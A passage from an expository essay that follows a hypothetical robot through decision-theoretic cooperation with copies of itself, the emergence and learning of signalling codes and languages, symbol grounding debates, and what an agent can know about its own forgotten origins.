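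Two kinds of oracle can give these agents a grain of truth. One extends the work on reflective oracles. The other, the reflective universal inductor, answers questions about the probabilities of the predictor that all the agents use, and that predictor in turn considers universes whose inhabitants use the oracle. Programs that get stuck before producing their next bit don't affect the predictor's probabilities, whereas a reflective oracle can distribute their missing probability arbitrarily. However, all the agents have to start with the same prior. Each can also ask only a limited number of questions per action, so they can only approximate planning over an endless future.

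### Why a simple universe might contain similar agents

Agents may resemble each other because they have a common origin, like five robots from one factory, or because they found the same solution to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that favours short hypotheses will take such resemblances into account without anyone telling it to.

For example, if a robot's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes 2,000 bits to describe. If both robots run the same program, the description takes 1,000 bits, plus perhaps ten to specify that the program runs twice. The universe with two copies is 2^990 times as probable as the universe with two unrelated programs.

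The robot still can't be nearly certain that its neighbour is a copy, because the neighbour could be running any of a vast number of other programs, many of them short. The prior probability of a copy is very roughly 2 to the power of minus 10, or one in a thousand, however long the robot's program is. But if a different program would match the robot's choices half the time, twenty matches in a row raise the odds that the neighbour is a copy from about 1:1,000 to about 1,000:1.

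Meulemans and colleagues prove that a simplicity prior always links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment, whatever programming language defines simplicity. For some pairs of agent and environment, the link can be arbitrarily strong. They also prove that, averaged over the universes in its prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one with separate beliefs. However, linked beliefs could slow an agent's learning in a world where the other agents are very different from it.

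### The twin prisoner's dilemma

These links matter most in a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two robots each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Our robot's reward depends on both choices:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Our robot cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Our robot defects | 5 | 1 |

The neighbour's rewards follow the same pattern. In the twin version, the two robots are exact copies and know it.

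Let s be the probability that the neighbour makes the same choice as our robot, whichever choice that is. The expected rewards are

cooperate: 3s + 0 × (1 − s) = 3s

defect: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperating is better if 3s > 5 − 4s, which means s must exceed 5/7, or about 0.71. For exact copies, s is 1, so cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1. With s at 0.75, as in the charger example, cooperating is only slightly better, at 2.25 against 2.

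This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. Its defenders reject the calculation because the robots choose separately, so our robot's choice can't affect its neighbour's. By defecting, our robot gets 5 instead of 3 if the neighbour cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour defects. It therefore does better by defecting in both cases, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

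Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is right for an agent outside the system it is modelling. Such an agent's action intervenes on the system from outside, so the agent should not treat it as evidence about how the system normally behaves. But an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe it is modelling. If it treats its choice as an outside intervention, it ignores evidence about every agent that deliberates in a similar way, and it predicts them less accurately.

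This reply seems stronger as an account of prediction than as a theory of choice. A causal decision theorist can accept that the twins will act alike and still deny that either twin's choice causes the other's. If she notices that she is inclined to cooperate, she can infer that her twin is too, and defect in the hope of getting 5. Her twin will reason the same way, so they will both get 1, but she can still say that she would have got nothing by cooperating. Evidential reasoners get 3 each, but this supports their theory only if decisions should be judged by how well the agents who make them tend to do.

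An agent that follows functional decision theory, a third approach, also cooperates with a copy of itself. It considers what would happen if the procedure that both agents follow gave a different answer. Nobody has precisely defined what that means for a procedure that can give only one answer. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem because their agent is uncertain which program it is running. It can therefore consider universes in which it cooperates and universes in which it defects, and act as if its choice decided which kind it lives in.

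Agents that can predict each other do not necessarily cooperate. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents use causal decision theory, and two of them could predict each other perfectly and still both defect.

### What embedded agents converge to

The Nash equilibrium doesn't allow for links between an agent's choice and its beliefs about others, so Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions. Each agent must choose the best available behaviour according to its own beliefs, including what it would infer about the others from taking each action. Those beliefs must also assign the correct probabilities to what the agents will do.

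The twins can meet both conditions by cooperating, provided each believes that if it defected, the other would too. Since both always cooperate, they never test this belief. To define the belief when defection has a probability of zero, Meulemans and colleagues start with beliefs in which both twins cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, then let ε shrink to zero. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the concept doesn't determine which outcome to expect.

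They prove that embedded agents get as close as one likes to an equilibrium of this kind in an endlessly repeated game if

- every agent has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty,
- every agent knows its own rewards and sees everyone's past actions, and
- every agent makes the best choice according to its beliefs.

If the agents also share the same predictive model, their behaviour approaches an embedded equilibrium. This stricter concept uses the actual links between the agents, not just each agent's beliefs about them.

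One of their examples shows how much the prior matters. Two identical agents repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 2, 3, 0 and 1 instead of 3, 5, 0 and 1, and each cares only about the current round. They don't know at first that they are identical. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly chosen strategy would defect in every round so far. A record in which both agents always defected has probability m if they share one strategy, but m² if they have separate ones, so each further round of mutual defection tends to favour the hypothesis that they share one. If the agents started with enough belief that they might be identical, they eventually start cooperating and never stop.

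The required prior probability of being identical depends on the prior probability of the strategy that defects forever, because two separate agents with that strategy would produce the same record. If that strategy has a prior of 0.1, the prior of being identical has to exceed 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent. Otherwise the agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues think that a preference for simple universes supports a high prior for identical agents. But "always defect" is a very short program, so a preference for simplicity favours it too, and the earlier calculation's one-in-a-thousand prior of being identical would be much too low here. Whether such twins learn to cooperate may therefore depend on details of the programming language.

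The guarantee is much weaker when agents have to learn what their rewards are or can't see everything the others do. Suppose our robot believes that using charger B would destroy it. It never goes there, so it never finds out that B is harmless, and all its predictions about what it does experience are correct. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this setting any set of fixed strategies, however bad, is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An embedded agent can also get stuck by treating its own unusual action as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Random exploration could correct these false beliefs, but it would be dangerous if one of the chargers really did destroy robots.

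### From the theory to actual robots

These agents are uncomputable, as are some of the universes they consider, so a real robot would have to approximate them. Meulemans and colleagues expect that the robot would then probably lose its grain of truth, but they don't know whether its predictions would get slightly worse or fail altogether.

The theory also puts few limits on how long learning takes. As in Solomonoff induction, the total expected prediction loss is bounded. If the true universe takes 10,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 10,000 bits. But it doesn't restrict when the agent makes its errors, so they could come at the worst moments. The theorems about equilibria guarantee only that the agents get close to an equilibrium after some finite time, which might be far longer than the lifetime of any robot.

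The evidence consists of proofs and small worked examples, not tests of working systems. Meulemans and colleagues note that many language models resemble the agents in their theory, because they also predict both their own actions and what they will observe. A network that has learned from records of interacting agents can predict them without simulating an endless regress. But such networks learn by adjusting their parameters on batches of recorded data, and nobody has shown that this is close enough to Bayesian updating over whole universes for the theorems to apply.

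Finally, all the agents have to consult the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this assumption crucial and leave removing it to future work. Suppose both robots now want to meet at a charger and don't care which. One consistent oracle could predict that both will go to A, and another that both will go to B. If the robots consulted different oracles, they could end up waiting at different chargers. Without a shared oracle, they would have to settle on a charger by trial and error or find a way to tell each other where they were going.

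## How could it acquire a language with no shared history?

Our robot and its neighbour want to meet at a charger, and each has a red light and a green light on its head. A red light means nothing until one robot uses it in a regular way and the other responds to it. If neither robot has a language, they have to make one up together. If the neighbour already has one, our robot can learn it by trying things and watching what happens. Our robot might also have only a library in an unknown language and nobody to ask, like the people who decoded the flickering stars.

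### Two robots and two lights

In 1969 David Lewis described a simple way for signals to acquire meanings. In his signalling game, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and chooses one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. A different act is right in each state, and both players win if the receiver chooses the right one. In the robots' version, only one of the chargers A and B has power at any time, and only our robot can see which. It flashes red or green, the neighbour drives to A or B, and both can charge if the neighbour picks the charger with power.

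Two codes work every time. Red can stand for A and green for B, or the other way round, and nothing about the colours favours either. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, analyse a learning rule that needs only some urns of balls or, in a robot's memory, a few counts:

1. Our robot has one urn for each charger, and each urn starts with a red ball and a green ball. It draws a ball from the urn for the charger with power, flashes that colour and puts the ball back.
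2. The neighbour has one urn for each colour, and each starts with a ball marked A and a ball marked B. It draws from the urn for the colour it saw, drives to that charger and puts the ball back.
3. If they win, each robot adds another ball of the kind it drew to the urn it drew from. If they lose, nothing changes.

The first three rounds might go like this:

| Round | Charger with power | Light | Neighbour drives to | Change to the urns | Chance of winning the next round |
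|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Red | A | One more red ball in the urn for A, one more A ball in the urn for red | 0.51 |
| 2 | B | Red | A | None | 0.51 |
| 3 | B | Green | B | One more green ball in the urn for B, one more B ball in the urn for green | 0.56 |

The chance was 0.5 at the start. After round 3, our robot flashes red for A with probability 2/3, and the neighbour responds to red by going to A with probability 2/3. They can also win by way of green, with probability 1/3 × 1/3. This gives

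4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9

when A has power, and the same when B does. Once every urn holds fifty balls of the favoured kind and one of the other, they win about 96 per cent of the time.

Argiento and colleagues prove that if the two states are equally likely, the share of rounds the players win approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. Each of the two codes emerges half the time, depending on early luck. This result isn't obvious, because the game also has bad equilibria. If our robot flashed at random and the neighbour ignored the light, neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour. But that arrangement is unstable, because when the robots happen to win a few times with red for A, red balls and A balls build up together, and each makes the other more useful.

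Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that the players needn't know they are in a communication game. So this route doesn't require a theory of mind. It also leaves open whether red means "A has power" or "go to A", because the neighbour does the same thing either way.

### Codes that stall

With three chargers and three colours, the robots can get stuck in a code that only partly works. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) describes a case that we can apply to our robots. Our robot flashes red for both A and B, and green or blue at random for C. The neighbour responds to red by going to A or B at random, and to green or blue by going to C. They win whenever C has power and half the time otherwise, which is 2/3 overall.

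Green is redundant, but neither robot can fix this alone. If our robot started using green for B and only blue for C, the neighbour would still respond to green by driving to C. They would then lose whenever B had power, and their success rate would fall to 1/2.

Barrett and Zollman simulated games of different sizes, running each a thousand times for a million rounds. The urns failed to reach a full code in 9.6 per cent of runs with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. The partial codes were still useful, with success rates approaching 2/3 for three states and mostly between 75 and 87.5 per cent for eight.

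Learning for longer wouldn't reliably help. Hu and colleagues prove, for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals, that the chance of winning rises on average and eventually settles, but the final code can be imperfect. One signal may cover several states, and one state may have several signals, but a state that shares its signal can't also have another. For example, red can cover A and B while C has two signals of its own. Every code of this kind has some chance of being the final one. With two states and two signals, only codes that give each state its own signal qualify, because if one state took both signals the other would have none.

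Learning stalls because the urns keep every ball from past partial successes. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after a win and removed one after a loss, the share of eight-state runs that reached or approached a full code rose from 41 to 89 per cent. A code is also harder to learn when some states are more common than others. If charger A had power nine times in ten, the neighbour could ignore the lights, always drive to A and win 90 per cent of the time.

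The robots also start the game with several advantages. Our robot can already tell the states apart, the neighbour can tell the signals apart, and both find out whether they won. Both also want the same outcome, whereas the neighbour in the earlier charger game wanted a charger to itself and would have gained nothing by keeping to a code.

### Quine's rabbit

If the neighbour already speaks a language, our robot has to learn it instead of settling on whichever code emerges first. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a linguist who arrives without an interpreter among people whose language is unrelated to any he knows. Quine called the linguist's task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, somebody says "gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "rabbit". Once he has worked out how people say yes and no, he can test his guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and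 seeing whether they agree.

But whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts, and so is a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" could refer to any of these, and people would say yes at the same times whichever it meant. The linguist might point at an ear and then at a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. To do so, he has to translate "the same", and someone who thinks "gavagai" means "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything people are disposed to say and still conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals works similarly, because a change in the planner can compensate for any change in the goal.

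*Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) gives an example that involves no pointing. Alice, an extraterrestrial, talks to Bob, a human, by radio. Bob's dictionary of her language is perfect except that it swaps "left" with "right", "clockwise" with "anticlockwise", and so on. If the swapped words play symmetrical roles in the language, the conversation will make sense to both of them, and neither will notice the mistake.

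Juba and Sudan decide that an interaction should count as a success if nobody can distinguish it from one. Alone, this rule would be too broad, because Bob can't distinguish one silent Alice from another. So they ask what Bob wants from the conversation.

### Trying interpretations and checking them

In the main example, Bob wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him, and Alice can solve such problems. He goes through all the programs that might let him talk to her, each of which amounts to an interpretation of her language. He uses each one to question her and then checks the result. For instance, if he asked for the factors of 8,051 and an interpretation turned her reply into "83 and 97", he could confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers.

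Most hard problems have no check as simple as multiplication. For these, Bob uses an interactive proof, in which a weak checker asks a powerful respondent a series of partly random questions. If the original answer is false, the replies will almost certainly fail the check. A wrong interpretation therefore wastes Bob's time but rarely leads him to accept a wrong answer. He also limits how long he spends on each program and allows more time on later passes, so a program that never finishes can't keep him from trying the others.

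Alice has to be helpful, which means that some program could get right answers from her in a reasonable time, whatever messages she had received before. This excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before every reply and reverses the answer if it lands heads, and one who stops replying after Bob's first nonsensical message.

Juba and Sudan prove that with a sufficiently powerful and helpful Alice, Bob can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the calculation takes. They also prove that he can't solve harder problems if Alice might be speaking any efficient translation of her language, because for every program he could use, some helpful Alice would mislead him. Bob can therefore learn from a stranger only what he can verify, since PSPACE is also the class of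 problems whose answers an interactive proof can check.

Bob may also want to talk to someone who is no more capable than he is. Juba and Sudan suggest a game in which he asks Alice to pick something at random, send him a puzzle made from it and then send the solution. For example, she could multiply two large prime numbers and send the product first and the primes later. This is easy for her because she starts with the primes. Bob can't find the primes himself, but he can check them when they arrive. If Alice does this, he has evidence that she understood his request and can compute. Juba and Sudan think that Alice could also send such puzzles and their solutions without being asked, and that Bob might treat them as a sign of intelligence.

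Juba and Sudan contrast their approach with Lincos, a language that the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed in 1960 for radio messages to other worlds. Lincos was meant to teach mathematics, physics and simple stories through examples, but examples don't determine which rule applies to new cases. "2 ∘ 2 = 4" is correct if ∘ stands for addition, multiplication or raising to a power. Adding "3 ∘ 5 = 8" rules out the last two, but stranger rules still fit. Juba and Sudan object that Freudenthal relied on a humanlike recipient, who would guess the rule he had in mind.

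### Feedback from the world

Our robot is more likely to need a battery than the answer to a question. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extend the method to almost any goal. In their model, a user needs a server's help to achieve some effect on the world. For example, a computer has to print a picture but doesn't know which format the printer accepts. They take the idea that meaning lies in what communication achieves from philosophers such as Wittgenstein, who imagined a builder calling "slab!" and an assistant bringing one.

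The user needs a test that it can carry out itself, which they call sensing. The test must have two properties:

- It is safe if it eventually comes out negative whenever the user is making no progress.
- It is viable if it comes out positive when the user has a suitable way of talking to its partner.

Our robot could use its battery level as the test, by flashing a request, waiting, and checking whether its charge has gone up. A test that always came out positive would be viable but not safe, because the robot would never drop a useless interpretation. If the test always came out negative, the robot would give up even the right interpretation as soon as it tried it, so the test would be safe but not viable.

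Goldreich and colleagues prove that with a safe and viable test, a single strategy works for every helpful partner in a given class. The user acts on one interpretation until the test comes out negative, then moves to the next. It makes a limited number of mistakes and then keeps succeeding, although it may never be certain that it has made its last one. Goldreich and colleagues argue that a user who waited for certainty would wait forever, while a false interpretation does only bounded damage. But the bound is on the number of mistakes, not the harm each one can do, and a single misunderstood request to a neighbour that operates a metal press could destroy the robot.

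A robot that can see its neighbour can also correct the mistake that Alice and Bob couldn't detect. If it asks the neighbour to turn left and the neighbour turns right, it has swapped the two words. Quine's puzzle remains, since a neighbour that fetches a rabbit also fetches all of its parts. But the robot gets the rabbit under either translation.

### Why a password makes the search so long

This method can be very slow. Suppose the neighbour ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular string of forty 0s and 1s. The neighbour is still helpful, because a robot that knew the string could get everything it wanted. But there are about a trillion possible strings, and the neighbour ignores all the wrong ones alike, so each failure rules out only the string just tried. At one attempt per second, the search would take about 17,000 years on average.

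Juba and Sudan had already used passwords to show that Bob's search must sometimes take exponentially long, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard. Goldreich and colleagues prove a similar result for any goal that the user can't make progress on alone. Whatever strategy the user follows, some password of ℓ bits will cause it to make at least

2^((ℓ − 3)/2)

errors. For forty bits this is about 370,000, and for eighty bits about 390 billion. The bound is much lower than the number of possible passwords because their definition doesn't count every fruitless round as an error.

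With more detailed feedback, our robot would need far fewer attempts. If the neighbour's light flickered after every correct bit, the robot could find the password one bit at a time with at most forty mistakes. *Semantic Communications for Future Internet* (2022), a survey, cites a claim that building a universal user out of such tests is equivalent to designing an online learning algorithm, which revises its guesses as results come in. Some of these algorithms make few mistakes if each mistake rules out many possibilities. If every mistake eliminated half of the remaining interpretations, about twenty mistakes would be enough to find the right one among a million.

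*Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2010) calls inefficiency a principal criticism of this approach. Goldreich and colleagues don't recommend implementing their own strategy. They conjecture that for some natural classes of partners, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the right interpretation's place on the list. That seems plausible for languages that evolved so that children could learn them, but less so for passwords, which are meant to be hard to guess.

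### Nothing but text

A robot alone in a library gets no feedback of this kind. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared its position to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who already knew another language might eventually succeed, as codebreakers do, by using their knowledge of languages and the world, but a person with no first language would go from one meaningless string of symbols to another forever.

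Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting some words directly to the senses and defining others in terms of those words. If a robot can pick out horses and stripes with its camera and has linked both to words, the definition "a zebra is a horse with stripes" will let it recognise the first zebra it sees. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (2025) argues that no finite set of starting experiences can ground every sentence a system can prove. But the paper's example is a sentence about that sentence's own grounding, much like Alexander's sentence D. Even if the proof is sound, it gives no reason to think a robot would have trouble learning words like "zebra" this way.

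In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller contributed a thought experiment about an octopus to the debate. As *To Dissect an Octopus* describes it, two people, A and B, live alone on remote islands and send each other text messages in English through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything that they write about, but it learns to predict their messages so well that it can take B's place. Then A writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only a stick. In Bender's lecture slides, the octopus replies "You're not going to get away with this!", which is an answer generated by GPT-2, an early language model.

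According to Bender, the octopus has observed only form, the strings of letters. To learn what the strings mean, it would need access to the outside world so that it could guess what speakers intend and test its guesses. If its earlier messages seemed meaningful, that was because A, a human listener, could make sense of them. In later slides, Bender (2025) rejects the comparison between language models and children, who learn language while interacting with people.

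The bear turned out to be a poor test. Current language models can give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about them, whereas the islanders may never have mentioned one. Bender's claim about meaning doesn't depend on this. An octopus that had read every book on bears could tell A what to do, but without further help it couldn't pick out a bear in a camera image, because nothing would connect the word to its own inputs.

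Bender's second thought experiment involves no emergency. The blog post *trip to library* (2025) quotes her asking readers who know no Thai to imagine being in the National Library of Thailand, with access to every book except those that contain pictures or any writing that isn't Thai. With enough time, they could learn which strings of letters tend to appear together. *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand* (Bjarnason, 2023) quotes her conclusion that the system's only knowledge is of the "distribution of linguistic form."

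However, the visitor to the library already has a first language, so she is more like Harnad's codebreaker than a blank learner. She knows that weeks have seven days, so if she found seven words that kept appearing in the same order, she might guess that they were the days of the week, though the cycle alone wouldn't tell her which was Monday. Whether she could learn the language depends on how much the books have in common with what she already knows.

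### What text alone can yield

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what a learner with no other language could gain from assertions, which are passages that give indirect clues to the meanings of expressions. For example, a line in a computer program may assert that two expressions have the same value. To achieve what the paper calls emulation, the system only has to find representations that preserve relations between the values, such as equality. It doesn't have to discover the values themselves.

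If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, assertions are enough for the system to emulate the language. For instance, it could list all the expressions from shortest to longest and represent each one by the first on the list that it can tell has the same value. "2 + 3", "4 + 1" and "5" would then share one representation. But if values depend on context, emulation can become uncomputable, meaning that no program could emulate every such language. In a computer program, "x + 1" equals 3 after "x = 2" and 6 after "x = 5". Ordinary languages have many expressions that depend on context, including "I", "here" and "the nearest charger".

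The positive result gives Bender's critics only limited support, because a system could learn that "the morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same thing without knowing where to look for it. The negative result is also limited. Even if no program can learn every language in a class, many of those languages may be easy to learn, and Merrill and colleagues don't show that English is one of the hard ones.

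### Translation without paired examples

An agent that already has one language can use it to learn another, even without a dictionary. For example, if someone encrypts an English text by replacing each letter with another, always in the same way, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible substitutions, so specifying the right one takes about 88 bits. Specifying a randomly chosen letter takes 4.7 bits, but English is predictable enough that a good code needs only about 1.5 bits per letter. Each letter therefore provides about 3.2 bits of evidence against wrong solutions, and 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters are enough, in principle, to leave only one solution that reads as English.

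In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) consider a harder case, translating animal calls into English without any paired translations. The calls may also differ from English in subject matter and structure. For two simplified models of language, they prove bounds on how much text a translator needs, and they check these bounds on artificial data. They conclude that translating animal communication may be feasible if it is complex enough. Complexity helps because a wrong translation of a long, intricate exchange would soon produce nonsense, whereas three alarm calls could stand for almost any three English sentences.

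"A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication" analyzes translation without assuming that the two languages share topics or structure. With no paired examples and no feedback, the only sign that a translation is wrong is that it sounds implausible. So the translator has to know in advance what a plausible message is, and correct translations have to sound plausible, which a whale's remarks about echoes might not.

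Other researchers rely directly on similar structure. Many AI models turn a text or an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. Two models trained separately may place the same items in quite different positions, but the distances between the items may still match. Suppose that in our robot's embedding, "charger" and "battery" are 1 unit apart, "battery" and "door" are 4 apart, and "charger" and "door" are 4.5 apart. In the neighbour's embedding, the unknown symbols X and Y are 4 units apart, Y and Z are 1 apart, and X and Z are 4.5 apart. The distances match only if X is "door", Y is "battery" and Z is "charger".

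*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method designed to find such matches between large models without using known pairs of corresponding items. It trains a network to satisfy two conditions: translating an embedding into the other model's space and back should return the original embedding, and a second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones. The method depends on the two models arranging their items in similar ways.

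Such arrangements can be similar even between pictures and text. *DuoJEPA* (2026) compares an embedding of X-ray images with a separately trained embedding of the written reports on them. A single rotation of the whole space, with a change of scale, matched items with their partners 77 to 80 per cent of the time. For satellite images the figure was about 83 per cent. Without the rotation, the matches were no better than chance.

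That result suggests that the structure of a text can resemble the structure of what the text describes. If so, an octopus that had learned English from the cable and later received a camera might identify a bear by looking for the thing whose relations to other things match the relations of "bear" to other words. But *DuoJEPA* used known pairs of images and reports to find the rotation. The experiment shows that the two spaces are similar, but it doesn't show that an octopus could work out how to align them without any pairs.

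Symmetry limits every method of this kind. If "charger" and "battery" were equally far from "door", our robot couldn't tell which of the neighbour's symbols was which. "Left" and "right" would cause the same problem if they were perfectly symmetrical, but most people write with their right hand, so an agent that had read about people and could watch them might work out which word was which.

### Feedback, a shared world and similar structure

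The methods differ in what they require from the agent's situation:

| Route | What the agent has to observe | What it assumes about the other side | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up a code | Whether each attempt succeeded | It gains from the same outcomes and is learning too | The code stalls with some states sharing a signal |
| Learning a partner's language | Progress towards its own goal | It would help someone who spoke to it in the right way | The search takes too long |
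| Translating or aligning text | A large sample of the other language | Its messages sound plausible in translation, or its concepts are arranged in a similar way | Several matchings fit equally well |

The first two routes need a shared world, at least in the sense that a signal can affect something both agents can respond to. The third seems to need one too, though less obviously. The images and reports in *DuoJEPA* had similar structures because they were about the same patients, and people who have never met write similar things about bears because bears are similar everywhere. Two agents from worlds with nothing in common would have little reason to arrange their concepts alike.

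A robot in a room with its neighbour can study the structure of the neighbour's messages and also test its interpretations by interacting. If it takes forty bits to specify the right interpretation, finding it by testing alone could take a trillion attempts. If the structure of the messages had already narrowed the possibilities to sixteen, the robot would need at most fifteen failed tests to identify the right one. Testing also helps when the structure is symmetrical, so that the messages fit equally well with left and right swapped. A single request to turn left can then reveal a mistake that more text might never expose.

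This works best for words such as "left" and "battery", because the neighbour can act on them while our robot watches. A sentence like "an engineer replaced your memory last night" is harder. The neighbour can't do anything that directly shows whether our robot has understood it, so our robot has to work out its meaning from how the same words are used in sentences it can test.

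## What can it know about its origins if it does not remember being trained?

Even if our robot understands the sentence "an engineer replaced your memory last night", it can't check the claim against its memory, because a replaced memory need not contain any record of the replacement. Its detailed logs of driving round the room last week might be copies of another robot's. A large language model, by contrast, can give the year the French Revolution began and the temperature at which water boils, but it has no record of reading either fact.

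### A world that is five minutes old

In 1921 Bertrand Russell pointed out that it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, with people who remember a past that never happened. Remembering happens in the present, so a memory doesn't guarantee that the remembered event took place. Tree rings and old letters can't rule this out, since they would also be five minutes old. Russell found the hypothesis uninteresting and used it only to distinguish a memory from the event it is supposed to be about.

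The hypotheses that the world is old and that it began five minutes ago predict the same inputs, so the agent can only use its priors to choose between them. A preference for short programs favours the old world. Its program can start from a simple state and let the laws of physics produce the details, such as the narrow tree rings from a dry summer and the letters in which people complained about it. The program for the young world must either list all such details and make them agree, or calculate the whole history and then specify that only the last five minutes happened.

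This doesn't rule out a smaller version of the hypothesis, in which the world is old and only the robot is new. Factories do fill new machines with data, so "this memory came from a file" is a short hypothesis and often true. Something like it is true of every language model, which starts running with knowledge of events from long before it existed. The model therefore has to rely on beliefs whose sources it can't name, and philosophers disagree about what could justify them.

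### Forgotten evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described a woman who reads in a good newspaper that broccoli is healthy and later forgets where she learned it. Most people would say she is still justified in believing it. But she can no longer produce any evidence, which is awkward for internalism, the view that justification depends only on what is in a person's mind now. *About Time (and Place and Memory)* describes the alternative, a historical theory, in which the forgotten evidence can still justify the belief because of the part it played in the past.

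Internalists reply that the woman does have present support for her belief, because she recalls it vividly, feels confident about it and knows that her memory is generally reliable. Goldman answered that someone who got the same idea from a disreputable source, and had also forgotten the source, could be just as confident, so the internalist would have to call both beliefs equally justified. McGrath argues in *The justification of memory beliefs* that such debates often confuse whether someone acquired a belief in a good way with whether they are now justified in keeping it. If we separate these questions, we can say that both people are justified in keeping their belief, although only one acquired it well.

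A language model has learned some things from encyclopedias and others from jokes, and may be equally confident of both. It can't tell by reflection which beliefs came from reliable sources, but it can find better evidence for them. If a robot uses its sensors to check 200 of its stored beliefs about its building and finds 194 correct, it has reason to trust unchecked beliefs of the same kind, wherever they came from. The check is little evidence for beliefs of a different kind, such as those about who built the robot. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* lists the problem of forgotten defeat, in which someone keeps a belief after forgetting the evidence against it. Training could presumably have the same effect if a model learned a rumour thoroughly and its correction badly.

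### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman raises the more radical possibility that beliefs without the right history aren't even meaningful. In his 1987 story, lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it couldn't recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and couldn't mean "house" by the sound "house", because it had never learned the word from houses or from people who talked about them.

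Davidson relied on semantic externalism, the view that the meaning of a word depends partly on things outside the speaker. Hilary Putnam had argued for this view with an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry. Someone there could be in the same brain state as someone on Earth but use the word "water" to refer to a different liquid.

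Many philosophers find the conclusion about Swampman hard to accept. He could drive home, order dinner and warn somebody about a fire, and the easiest explanation is that he knows what his words mean. Davidson's defenders can reply that Swampman's words will acquire meanings as he deals with real houses and fires, but this would happen without any important change inside him. Defenders can also say that the case is too improbable to be a good test of a theory of meaning.

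A trained model has what Davidson said Swampman lacks, a causal history connecting its words to things. Its use of "water" goes back, through its training text, to people who drank water and wrote about it. Bender's octopus thought experiment was meant to test whether a connection through text alone is enough for meaning. Copying the model to a new computer preserves the connection, but a file produced by tossing coins would lack it, even if every bit happened to match.

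Swampman's knowledge of the world would also be much more reliable than his knowledge of his own past. He would be right about where Davidson's house was but would wrongly believe that he had lived there. A language model trained on people's writing could make the same kind of mistake, because most of the first-person sentences it learned from are about someone else.

### Could its knowledge be an accident?

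Some physicists take accidental duplicates seriously. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a Boltzmann brain as matter that randomly and briefly assembles into an exact copy of a human brain, with false memories. If the universe lasts long enough and keeps fluctuating at random, such brains will vastly outnumber ordinary observers. An observer who accepts this cosmology seems forced to conclude that it is probably a Boltzmann brain.

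The physicist Sean Carroll argued in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) that this conclusion undermines itself. The observer believes the cosmology because it remembers measurements and calculations. If it is a fluctuation, those memories arose by chance and provide no reason to believe the cosmology. Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, because it can't be both true and justifiably believed, and he recommends giving it a prior of zero or nearly zero.

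*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page, 2017) agrees that the theory is unstable but argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject it. Most random brains would have jumbled memories. If only one in a billion had orderly memories, an observer with orderly memories could favour, by a billion to one, a theory in which nearly all observers have them. Carroll doesn't rely on this argument because, in a fluctuating universe, almost all observers with exactly our data would still have formed by chance. So the dispute is partly about whether to count all observers or only those with our data.

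Carroll's argument applies to a robot that uses its stored knowledge of physics to conclude that this knowledge arose by chance, but not to one that believes engineers designed it. If engineers trained the robot on measurements and books, that explains why its beliefs are often true, so believing this gives the robot reason to trust the evidence for that belief.

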